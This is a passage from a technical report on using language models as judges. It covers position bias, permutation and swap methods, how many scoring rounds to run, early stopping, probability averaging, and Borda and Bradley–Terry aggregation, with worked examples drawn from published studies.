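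The gains on MT-Bench aren't clean evidence for swapping either. The human labels there include 24% ties, but four of the five judges declared a tie on only 3% or 4% of the pairs when they saw one order. Using both orders raised this to between 13% and 21%, and some of the new ties matched the human ones. The change corrected 31 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the counts were 19 and 16. Ties placed at random would have spoiled more verdicts than they corrected, so disagreement between the orders seems to identify close pairs. But part of the improvement comes just from letting the judges produce more ties.

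Soumik's most accurate set-up on MT-Bench combined the swap with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and reached 71.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Soumik suggests that the stronger prompt made verdicts more consistent between the two orders, which reduced ties. The published counts support this only for Claude Sonnet 4, whose ties fell from 33% to 12%. The share of ties rose by two to four percentage points for Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models, and didn't change for GPT-4o. Even Claude's fall probably has another cause, because reasoning alone cut its ties from 24% to 4% when the candidates were shown in only one order. A better prompt may make verdicts more accurate, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to remove the effect of order.

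### Permutation self-consistency

Tang and colleagues developed a method of shuffling for whole lists, which they call permutation self-consistency. The models they tested are now old, but the method works with any model that can rank a list. It has two steps:

1. Shuffle the list at random, ask the model to rank it, and repeat this *m* times. The experiments used *m* = 20.
2. Find the ranking that disagrees least with all *m* rankings together. For each possible ranking, count the pairs of candidates that it puts in the opposite order from each of the *m* rankings, add up the counts, and choose the ranking with the lowest total. This is the Kemeny–Young ranking.

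Suppose three rounds produce the rankings XYZ, YXZ and XZY. XYZ differs from each of the other two on one pair, for a total of two differences. Every other ranking has a total of at least three, so XYZ is the result.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known correct order. The models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, sorted ten words alphabetically, and unscrambled the sentences of a mathematics problem. Each task had 100 examples. The table shows the correlation with the correct order (Kendall's τ, multiplied by 100) for the median single run and for the combined ranking.

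| Task and ranking | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions, single run | 34.7 | 27.9 | 64.0 | 83.5 |
| Expressions, combined | 52.9 | 31.3 | 75.2 | 89.6 |
| Words, single run | 55.3 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 89.9 |
| Words, combined | 74.2 | 81.0 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Sentences, single run | 46.7 | 61.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Sentences, combined | 65.3 | 71.2 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

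All seven models in the study improved on all three tasks, and the gains tended to be larger where a single run did badly. The combined ranking also beat the best of the individual runs, so the improvement didn't come only from avoiding unlucky orders.

The combined ranking of search results beat the best of three ordinary runs in 13 of 16 tests. It helped RankVicuna least, with an average gain of 0.4%. That model's developers had already trained it on shuffled lists, so it probably had less position bias to remove.

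Combining the rankings cancels some of the model's preference for certain positions, but this explains only part of these gains. The model can also make a mistake in one order that it doesn't make in another, for no systematic reason, and combining the rankings outvotes such mistakes too. Adding randomness by raising the sampling temperature had little effect on most tasks and made the results for unscrambling sentences much worse.

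Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as *m* grows, provided that each ranking gets at least some candidates in the right order and places the rest at random. The proof doesn't cover a judge that makes the same mistake whatever order the candidates are listed in. If a judge prefers "$25" to "twenty-five dollars" wherever they appear in the prompt, the combined ranking will also place "$25" higher.

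*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to judging. Its judge is given the candidates in several orders and each time returns a ranking and scores from 0 to 100. A program matches the results to the candidates and averages them, giving most of the weight to the scores and ranks.

### Shuffling the options in a rubric

Shuffling the candidates does nothing about the other position bias mentioned earlier, a judge's preference for scores in certain places in the rubric.

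*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests balancing the order in which a rubric lists its scores. For a five-point rubric, it uses the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so each score appears twice in each position. Six open models scored stories and summaries that people had also rated. The study compared three ways of using ten calls per item: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the normal order ten times.

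Balanced and random orders gave almost the same correlation with the human ratings, with differences between −0.008 and +0.015. Balanced orders did significantly better than the repeated normal order, by 0.018 to 0.083, in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never did significantly worse. Ten repetitions of the normal order gave 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders, while three balanced orders gave 70%.

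The experiment shows that varying the order helps judges that run at temperature zero, but not how much of the help comes from removing position bias. At that temperature, repeating the prompt ten times gave nearly the same score each time, so the comparison is not strong evidence that varying the order helps far more than repetition in general. Different orders gave different whole-number scores, and averaging them can separate items that would otherwise both get a 4. This alone could raise the correlation without reducing bias. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved in this way when the researchers raised its temperature, while its position bias stayed the same. It also gained more from balanced orders on the summaries than the much more biased Gemma-3-27B (0.050 against 0.027).

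Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the model to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

The order of the criteria also matters. When one prompt asked for several scores, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points out of 5. A punctuation rubric with separate scores for commas, sentence endings and quotation marks could have the same problem, and a developer would have to shuffle those criteria separately from the candidates.

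### Effects that remain after shuffling

A recent pun-translation competition shows that order can still matter after a developer has shuffled the candidates. In *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026) had language models translate 4,061 English puns into French for Task 2 of JOKER at CLEF 2026. Two of the models wrote twelve candidates for each pun. A program removed the models' names, gave the candidates five-digit identifiers and shuffled them. A judge then ranked its top five from the perspectives of a comedian, a linguist, an editor and a translator, and the candidate with the most points went through to a final. Each final had four candidates in a new random order, and the researchers used three different judges.

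Taylor and colleagues report that the order still influenced which candidates the judges selected, but they don't give the size of the effect. The finding isn't surprising, because shuffling once only randomises which candidate benefits from a judge's preference for a position. Over thousands of puns, the benefit should roughly even out between the models, but the order may still determine the winner for any one pun. The researchers needed a winner for each pun, so they suggest repeating the evaluation in several orders. Position bias is much less of a concern for a developer who only wants to compare two punctuation systems over a large test set.

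Some of the judges' preferences don't depend on a candidate's position, so shuffling can't cancel them. With equal weight on the four points of view, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own translation as the winner for 65.0% of the puns, while GPT-5.5 chose Gemini's translation for 40.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 29.0%. All three judges saw the same finalists without names. Soumik found that four of five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Swapping the order changed the strength of this preference by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

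### Correcting the judge instead

Shuffling may make little difference for some newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and all eight did change their verdicts. For judges that are sensitive to order, there are alternatives to running every comparison in several orders.

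One is to estimate the order effect and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons that can include a term for order. With that term, the formula is the one given earlier for *q* and *b*, where *q* is the difference between two systems' strengths. The developer estimates all the strengths and *b* together from all the verdicts. The orders have to vary, but they don't have to be perfectly balanced.

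In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the tie rule discards information and that bias may not combine with quality by addition or multiplication. Their method corrects the probability that the judge gives to each label. On a sample of pairs, it swaps the positions and the labels separately and looks for a correction that makes the answers agree. The corrected probability of "A" should stay the same if only the positions change, and should become one minus its old value if "A" refers to the other candidate. The correction may stretch or compress the probabilities but not change their order. The method needs no human labels, and once the developer has found the correction, each new pair needs only one call. However, the method needs access to the judge's probabilities, and it applies the same correction to every pair with the same original probability, even if the order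 of the candidates matters more for some pairs.

Changing the model itself can also remove the effect of list order. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the position numbers that the model uses internally. The method sorts the candidates by a fixed rule, such as the alphabetical order of their tokens. While the model processes a candidate, it treats the list as if it had been rotated to put that candidate last, so it can use all the others as context. This needs only one run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. Yoon and colleagues also tested it on question answering rather than judging.

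A consistent answer may still be biased. The model writes its verdict with the candidates in sorted order, which depends on their text. Two versions of a sentence that differ only in a comma after "After lunch" would therefore always appear in the same order, however the developer listed them. If the model favours one end of the list, it might favour the same comma style throughout the test, and shuffling could no longer average that out.

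## How many scoring rounds are worth running

Each extra scoring round costs as much as the first but usually adds less. A developer has to decide how many rounds to run and whether to spend the money on more test sentences instead.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose a judge prefers system X's version of a sentence to system Y's in 80% of rounds. If the developer runs three rounds and takes the majority verdict, X wins when all three rounds favour it or exactly two do:

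0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

More generally, let *p* be the probability that one round gives the judge's usual answer, and let *R* be an odd number of rounds. If the rounds are independent and there are only two possible verdicts,

P(majority gives the usual answer) = Σ C(*R*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*R* − *k*), for *k* from (*R* + 1)/2 to *R*

where C(*R*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rounds out of *R*.

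| One round | Three rounds | Five rounds | Eleven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |

Voting helps most when the judge has a clear but imperfect preference. If the judge picks the same candidate in 95% of single rounds, there is little left to correct. If the rate is only 55%, the other candidate still has more than a one in three chance of winning the majority after eleven rounds.

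A second round doesn't make a vote more accurate if a coin toss settles ties, because *p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, where *p* is the chance that a single round is right. Nor does a fourth round after three, or a sixth after five. Averaging points makes better use of an even number of rounds, because an even split then counts as a tie rather than an arbitrary win.

### The measured curve

*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows how much voting helped on real verdicts. Yagubyan took the most common verdict in each question's 50 trials as the reference, drew smaller random sets from those trials, and counted how often their majority matched it. A single trial matched the reference 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many trials it took to match it more often.

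| Questions | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | over 50 |

If every question had the same 86.6% chance of a match, three trials would reach 95% and eleven would reach 99.9%. The measured curve rises more slowly because a single trial almost always matched on some questions, leaving little for extra trials to correct, while on others it matched only about half the time. Applying the formula to each question's own flip rate and averaging the results gives about 90% for three trials and 94% for eleven, close to what Yagubyan measured.

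On the hardest questions, the reference is doubtful. A flip rate of 46% means 27 votes against 23, and 50 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about two times in three. Two transcripts that differ by an optional comma could easily produce such a result. A developer would do better to treat them as equal than to run 50 rounds to pick a winner.

The curve also measures agreement with the judge's 50-trial verdict, not correctness. That verdict can be wrong, although Yagubyan calls mismatches with it "incorrect outcomes". If a judge prefers the worse sentence in 60% of rounds, a vote over eleven rounds raises that sentence's chance of winning to 75%.

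Voting helped much less when people supplied the reference. In the transcript study by Jiang and colleagues, three rounds raised the judge's correlation with human labels by less than 0.01.

### More rounds or more sentences

Most developers want to know which system is better over a whole test set, so noise on individual sentences partly averages out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With *N* items and *R* rounds,

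variance of the average = item variance / *N* + noise variance / (*N* × *R*)

Item variance is how much the items' scores would still differ if the developer averaged each one over endless rounds. It matters because a different sample of sentences would give a different result. Extra rounds reduce only the effect of noise on the result, while extra items reduce the effect of both noise and item variance.

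Roughly 55% of the variance in Yagubyan's pointwise scores was item variance and 45% was noise. That probably overstates the noise, for the reasons given in the section on run-to-run variation, but it is adequate as an example. In the table, the variance with one round is set to 100.

| Test | Judge calls | Item part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* items, one round | *N* | 55 | 45 | 100 |
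| *N* items, three rounds | 3*N* | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| *N* items, eleven rounds | 11*N* | 55 | 4 | 59 |
| 3*N* items, one round | 3*N* | 18 | 15 | 33 |

Three scoring rounds cut the variance by 30%, but using the same number of calls to score new items cuts it by 67%. No number of rounds could cut it by more than 45%.

For a fixed number of judge calls, this formula always favours one round per item. Extra rounds make sense when new items are scarce or expensive. Suppose a new sentence costs as much as *c* judge calls, because someone has to record it and run every system on it. The best number of rounds for a fixed budget is then

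*R* = √(*c* × noise variance / item variance)

If a sentence costs as much as ten calls, this gives √(10 × 45/55), or about three rounds.

Studies of human raters differ on whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But in simulations based on seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same budget. Extra ratings per item can't have this effect when the metric is a plain average of independent ratings, so the result probably depends on the other metrics in that study.

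### When two systems share the same sentences

The 55/45 split describes scores for single answers. When two systems process the same sentences, what counts is how much the difference between their scores varies from sentence to sentence. A sentence full of names and numbers may lower both scores, but most of that effect disappears when the developer subtracts one from the other. The item variance of the difference is

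Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y)

Suppose two systems' scores each have an item variance of 55 and a noise variance of 45, and the item parts have a correlation of 0.8. The item variance of the difference is 55 + 55 − 88 = 22. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the noise variance of the difference is 45 + 45 = 90. Three rounds cut the total from 112 to 52, a reduction of 54%, compared with 30% for a single system's score. Three times as many items would still cut it by 67%.

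In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that noise typically contributed more to the difference than the items did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing the scores or averaging repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. This noise came from the tested models' answers, but the same arithmetic applies to noise from a judge.

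Item variance doesn't matter if the developer cares only about a particular set of sentences, such as a navigation system's fixed phrases. Extra rounds are then the obvious way to reduce the error.

Neither rounds nor sentences can remove one judge's peculiar liking for one of the systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, includes a term for this. With one judge, and with some of Anand's terms combined, the variance of the difference between two systems is

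2 × [*a*/*N* + *b* + *c*/(*N* × *R*)]

Here *a* is the variation in a system's relative score from item to item, *b* is the variation between judges in how much they favour a system, and *c* is the noise. *b* is not divided by anything, so scoring more items does not reduce it. Anand collected 350,000 judgements, mostly scores from 0 to 5, and estimated that even with unlimited items, one judge could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark.

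Comparing answers side by side nearly solved this problem. When four judges compared each system with a fixed opponent, *b* was just over 1% of the variance between systems. This is encouraging for developers who rank transcripts, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's ratings to the choice of judge. Noise between repeats was large for single items but accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's average. For pointwise scores, at least, adding a second judge may help more than running a second round.

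### A new order for every round

Extra rounds do more good if each one uses a new order, because repeating one order leaves the position effect in place. Suppose the difference between two systems has an item variance of 0.40, a noise variance of 0.30 and a position variance of 0.18, the value from the earlier example with three candidates. For three rounds on each of 100 sentences, the variance of the average difference is as follows:

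| Orders | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same order in all three rounds | (0.40 + 0.18 + 0.30/3) / 100 | 0.0068 |
| New random order in each round | (0.40 + 0.18/3 + 0.30/3) / 100 | 0.0056 |
| Three rotations | (0.40 + 0.30/3) / 100 | 0.0050 |

Here, reshuffling reduces the variance by 18%, or by 26% with rotations.

It matters even more at temperature zero, where sending an identical prompt again adds very little. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had the open model Qwen3.6-27B compare 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the prompt, both orders, and four calls for each combination. They divided the chance that two calls disagree into parts due to the wording, the order, the interaction between them, and the randomness of the call itself. Three of the four parts were:

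| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the call | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Order of the candidates | 0.055 | 0.178 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 |

At temperature zero, two identical calls disagreed only about 0.6% of the time, so a second identical round would nearly always repeat the first. The effect of order also more than tripled. A judge that otherwise picks X 60% of the time when X comes first and 40% when it comes second will always pick whichever comes first at temperature zero. The increase depends on the model, and for Gemma 4 31B the order effect rose only from 0.058 to 0.063.

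Feng and colleagues also combined verdicts in groups of four, using two wordings, each in both candidate orders. In five sets of such votes at temperature zero, 929 of Qwen's votes split evenly between the candidates. In 905 of those, all four calls had picked whichever candidate came first. With only one order, these votes would have looked unanimous.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 1, two thirds of that variance is noise, which can be averaged out by repeating the questions, but at temperature 0 all of it comes from differences between questions, so repetition doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to a judge choosing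 between two candidates.

Repetition is also useless if the service returns a stored answer. Anand found that the service connecting the study to its judges initially did this for 99.8% of repeated prompts, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Reshuffling changes the prompt, so it should avoid the problem until an order repeats.

Models that reason before giving a verdict may benefit more from repeated scoring. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 31B reason first, the chance that two identical calls disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%.

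### Stopping early

Giving every item the same number of rounds wastes calls because a few items cause most of the noise. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proves that equal allocation is not optimal when some items are noisier than others. Its method estimates each item's variance as the scores come in and scores the noisiest items more often.

A team at Spotify developed a simpler rule for pairs. In Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, the standard for comparison is a majority vote over 24 calls, 12 in each order. The rule aims for the same verdict with fewer calls:

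1. Ask the judge once in each order.
2. If one candidate has more votes, declare it the winner and stop.
3. If the votes are level, ask once more in each order and add the new votes to the total.
4. If the votes are still level after 12 calls in each order, declare a tie.

For example, the judge might compare X and Y as follows:

| Repetition | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Total votes, X to Y |
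|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | 1–1 |
| 2 | X | Y | 2–2 |
| 3 | X | X | 4–2 |

X wins after six calls. Stopping here is fairly safe because a judge nearly always gives a constant answer in at least one of the two orders. Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that this is the order that puts the judge's preferred candidate in the judge's preferred position. Once the verdict has changed with Y first, the verdict with X first should stay the same, and X should keep its lead. Between 0.7% and 6.3% of pairs broke this pattern, depending on the judge and the dataset.

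The team tested three unnamed models on pairs of search results and on four sets of paired answers. The table gives the average number of calls per pair as a range across the models.

| Method | Paired answers | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| One call in each order | 2 | 2 |
| Early stopping | 3.3 to 9.4 | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Confidence-based early stopping | 2.6 to 4.7 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| Full vote | 24 | 24 |

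On average, early stopping used 81% fewer calls than the full vote and matched its accuracy. A single call in each order was clearly less accurate. The confidence-based version used 87% fewer calls and was slightly less accurate than the full vote.

In the confidence-based version, the judge also outputs its confidence, which a linear model uses to estimate *g*, the gap between the two candidates' shares of the verdicts. The method then runs at most (1 − *g*) × 12 + 1 repetitions instead of 12, so a gap of 0.75 gives a limit of four. Over 12 repetitions, the losing candidate would get (1 − *g*) × 12 of the 24 votes, and each repetition that leaves the votes level gives it one of those votes.

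If the estimate of *g* were exact, the votes would separate before the method reached this limit. The extra saving therefore probably comes mainly from pairs that the method declares tied too soon because the model overestimates their gap. That would also explain the loss of accuracy.

The 87% figure also seems to leave out the calls used to fit the linear model. A tenth of the pairs get all 24 calls for the fitting and the others need at least two, so the average can't be below 4.2 calls per pair, yet the published averages go as low as 2.43. Including the missing calls reduces the saving to about 79%, slightly less than with the basic rule. The confidence-based version could still need fewer calls than the basic rule on a much larger test set, where the developer could fit the model on a smaller share of the pairs.

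The rule also depends on a low temperature, which was 0.1 in these tests. Suppose a noisier judge picks X 60% of the time in either order. X would then take the first lead in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of cases. A full vote of 24 calls would choose X about 84% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip.

Every test pair had a known better candidate, so breaking a tie was always useful. With two equally good transcripts, the rule could use all 24 calls on a comma that makes no difference. A limit of three or four repetitions would probably suit punctuation better. For longer lists, Vardasbi and colleagues suggest rotations instead of swaps, but they tested only pairs.

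### Averaging the judge's probabilities

A developer who can see the judge's probabilities may not need to repeat the scoring at all. At temperature zero, a judge writes only its most likely score, called the mode. The alternative is to calculate the mean of all the possible scores:

mean score = Σ (score × its probability)

Suppose the judge gives version A an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives version B an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the means are 8.4 and 7.9. If the judge writes only a score, the average over many rounds at temperature 1 would approach the mean, which can be calculated from these probabilities with one call per version.

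Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench and MT-Bench, using pairs of answers with known preferences. With four judges from 2024, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes a short explanation before its score. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two of the judges got right when they scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, with a tie counting as half right.

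| Judge and test | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation | Mode, explanation first | Mean, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |

Ties account for most of the mean's advantage. When scoring without explanations, GPT-4o gave both answers the same most likely score on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and Llama did so on 35%. On those pairs, choosing the answer with the higher mean was right about 70% of the time. Comparing good punctuation systems would probably produce many such ties, so the mean could be especially useful there, although the study did not test transcripts.

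Chain-of-thought, where the judge writes an explanation before its score, narrowed the distribution of scores. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Once the judge has written an explanation, the score probabilities follow from that line of reasoning and no longer reflect the conclusions it might have reached by another. When the researchers used the mean of the judges' score distributions, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Smaller judges often still needed the explanation to choose the better of two answers. The researchers didn't test averaging over several explanations, which is what repeated rounds with a reasoning judge would do.

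The probabilities also help when swapping the order changes a judge's verdict. In one test where Llama could declare a tie, combining its verdicts from the two orders gave the right answer on 56.7% of the RewardBench pairs. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised this to 73.1%, because the totals reflected which of the two conflicting preferences was stronger.

For whole lists, the mean was no more accurate than the ranking that GPT-4o wrote out. On the MT-Bench lists of six answers, the written ranking put 86.8% of pairs in the right order and the mean put 85.9%. The mean did better at estimating how certain each preference was, with a squared error of 0.133 against 0.168. Having GPT-4o compare every pair before writing the ranking lowered the ranking's accuracy to 83.7%.

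## How ranks are turned into points

After several rounds, a developer has a pile of rankings for each sentence and needs one score for each system. The usual way to get it is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century. With *n* candidates, the candidate with rank *r* gets

points = *n* − *r*

First place among three candidates is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. MinMo's 3-2-1 scale gives every system one extra point per verdict, which doesn't change the differences between systems.

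### Points as win rates

A candidate with rank *r* has *n* − *r* candidates below it, so its points in a strict ranking are simply the number of others it beats. Its average over many rounds is the sum of its win rates. For three systems,

average points for X = X's win rate against Y + X's win rate against Z

A system that beats one rival in 70% of rounds and the other in 90% averages 1.6 points.

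The candidate with the highest sum isn't always the one that wins every head-to-head contest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A.

| Candidate | First places | Borda points | Beats head to head |
|---|---|---|---|
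| A | 8 | 24 | nobody |
| B | 7 | 44 | A and D |
| C | 6 | 38 | A, B and D |
| D | 0 | 20 | A |

A has the most first places, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. C beats each of the others head to head, but beats B by only 11 votes to 10. B gets the most points because all 21 voters prefer B to D, while only 14 prefer C to D. Voting theorists still disagree about whether B or C should win.

### Ties

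Suppose a judge finds A and B equally good and C worse. It might return the ranks "1, 1, 3" or "1, 1, 2", which are two ways of writing the same verdict. Subtracting the ranks from 3 gives them different totals:

| Output and method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1, 1, 3", subtracting the rank | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "1, 1, 2", subtracting the rank | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Either output, sharing the places | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |

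In the last row, A and B each get the average of the points for first and second place. A program can work this out from the order alone, ignoring the numbers, by giving each candidate one point for every candidate below it and half a point for every candidate level with it. The points in every verdict then add up to 3, and a candidate's average is again the sum of its win rates against the others, counting a tie as half a win.

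Plain subtraction also gives tied candidates too many points. If a judge returns "1, 1, 1", all three get 2 points, the same as a candidate that beats both of the others.

### When the points reverse the winner

Suppose system A writes "$25", while B and C write "twenty-five dollars", and C also misplaces a comma. The judge always ranks B above C, but its preference between digits and words varies from round to round. In six of ten rounds it prefers digits and ranks the systems A, B, C. In the other four it prefers words and ranks them B, C, A.

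| Points for first, second and third | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-0 | 12 | 14 | 4 | B |
| 3-1-0 | 18 | 18 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 1-0-0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 1-0, with C removed | 6 | 4 | – | A |

B wins on the usual scale even though A beats B in six rounds out of ten. If first place is worth 1 point, second place *w* and third place 0, A gets 6 points and B gets 4 + 6*w*, so B wins whenever *w* is more than a third. Any scale that never gives a lower place more points than a higher one is a legitimate scoring rule, and the rankings don't determine which to use. The developer should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

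B's win also depends on C being in the ranking. In the four rounds that A loses, C comes between B and A, so A falls two places instead of one. A developer could exploit this by entering a slightly worse version of its own system with the same number style.

The same problem makes small leads in published averages hard to interpret. MinMo averaged 2.58 points for English punctuation, compared with 2.49 for Whisper and 1.40 for SenseVoice-L. If tied systems received the full points for their shared rank, as MinMo's totals suggest, these invented verdicts would produce exactly the same averages:

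| Verdict, best first | Share of verdicts |
|---|---|
| Whisper, MinMo, SenseVoice-L | 42% |
| MinMo, SenseVoice-L, Whisper | 20% |
| MinMo and Whisper tied, SenseVoice-L third | 17% |
| MinMo, Whisper, SenseVoice-L | 11% |
| All three tied | 10% |

In this example, the judge ranks Whisper above MinMo in 42% of verdicts and MinMo above Whisper in 31%. MinMo still has the higher average because it never ranks below SenseVoice-L. The real verdicts were probably less lopsided, but only the head-to-head counts would show which of the two the judge ranked higher more often. Publishing those counts beside the averages would take almost no extra work.

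Finally, points don't measure how large a difference in quality is. C's misplaced comma might be barely noticeable or might change the meaning of the sentence, but B would finish one place above C either way.

### What the conversion does for noise and bias

Ranks are easy to average because a judge's strictness can vary between rounds without changing its ranking. The same transcript might get a raw score of 5 in a strict round and 8 in a lenient one. A single odd verdict also has a limited effect, because no candidate can gain or lose more than *n* − 1 points in a round. Run-to-run noise falls because of the averaging, not the conversion itself.

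The conversion doesn't correct any bias. If a judge always returns "a:1; b:2; c:3" and the prompt always lists X first and Z last, X averages 2 points, Y 1 and Z 0, regardless of what the sentences are. Only changing the order in the prompt can even out these scores.

### Points from shuffled lists

Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, combined all three remedies to compare eight language models' answers to 504 personal finance questions. Two judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, ranked the eight anonymous answers for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. DeepSeek-V3 ranked each set of answers five times and Kimi K2 three times, and the answers were shown in a new random order each time. First place earned 7 points and last place 0.

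Theerthala averaged the points over each judge's runs, then over the two judges, and then over the questions. The judges had different numbers of runs, so averaging all eight runs together would have given DeepSeek-V3 five eighths of the weight instead of half.

The two judges' rankings had an overall Kendall's τ of 0.64, so the judges put roughly 18% of the pairs in opposite orders. Theerthala calls this substantial agreement. It is reasonable for eight answers of varying quality, but the choice of judge still affected the results after shuffling and repetition.

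The study acknowledges that Borda points depend on which candidates take part and treat all gaps between ranks as equal. It still divides each model's average by its size in billions of parameters to measure efficiency. This ratio depends on the arbitrary choice to give last place zero points. A model with 8 billion parameters that averages 1.6 points gets 0.20 per billion, and a model with 32 billion that always comes first gets 0.22. If last place earned 1 point instead of 0, and every other rank also earned one more, the figures would be 0.33 and 0.25, so the smaller model would score higher with the same rankings. Differences between Borda averages don't depend on this choice, because the extra point cancels out.

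### Points from swapped pairs

A developer can also collect Borda points without asking for a full ranking. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in JETTS, a benchmark in which a judge picks the best of ten answers one model wrote to the same question. The judge compares every pair twice, once in each order. An answer gets 1 point if it wins both times and 0 if it loses both, and each answer gets 0.5 if the verdicts conflict. The answer with the most points over all pairs wins.

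JETTS judges each pair of answers in both orders, so ten answers, which form 45 pairs, take 90 calls. An answer can score at most 9 points, the same as for first place in a Borda count of ten candidates. If a judge always picks the answer shown first, all ten answers finish on 4.5 points, and JETTS chooses one at random.

Zhou and colleagues also had judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 5. Pairwise points worked better on seven of the eight datasets. Judges often gave several answers the same top rating, and the most lenient gave it to all ten. Separate ratings needed only ten calls, though, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. With three punctuation systems the difference is small, because comparing all three pairs in both orders takes six calls, the same as ranking the full list in all six orders.

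The point system didn't make up for weak judges. Zhou and colleagues measured how far a judge's choices closed the gap between the model's default answer and the best of the ten:

helpfulness = (judge's choice − default answer) / (best answer − default answer)

where each term is the average performance over a dataset. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.18. Prometheus-2 7B averaged −0.11, which means that a developer would have done better to keep the default answer. Choosing at random gave −0.19.

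### Bradley–Terry strengths

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength, β. Without a term for order, the probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

If *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, a program finds the strengths that maximise

Σ *W*ᵢⱼ × ln P(*i* beats *j*)

over all pairs in both directions. Only the differences between strengths matter, so one can set their average to zero.

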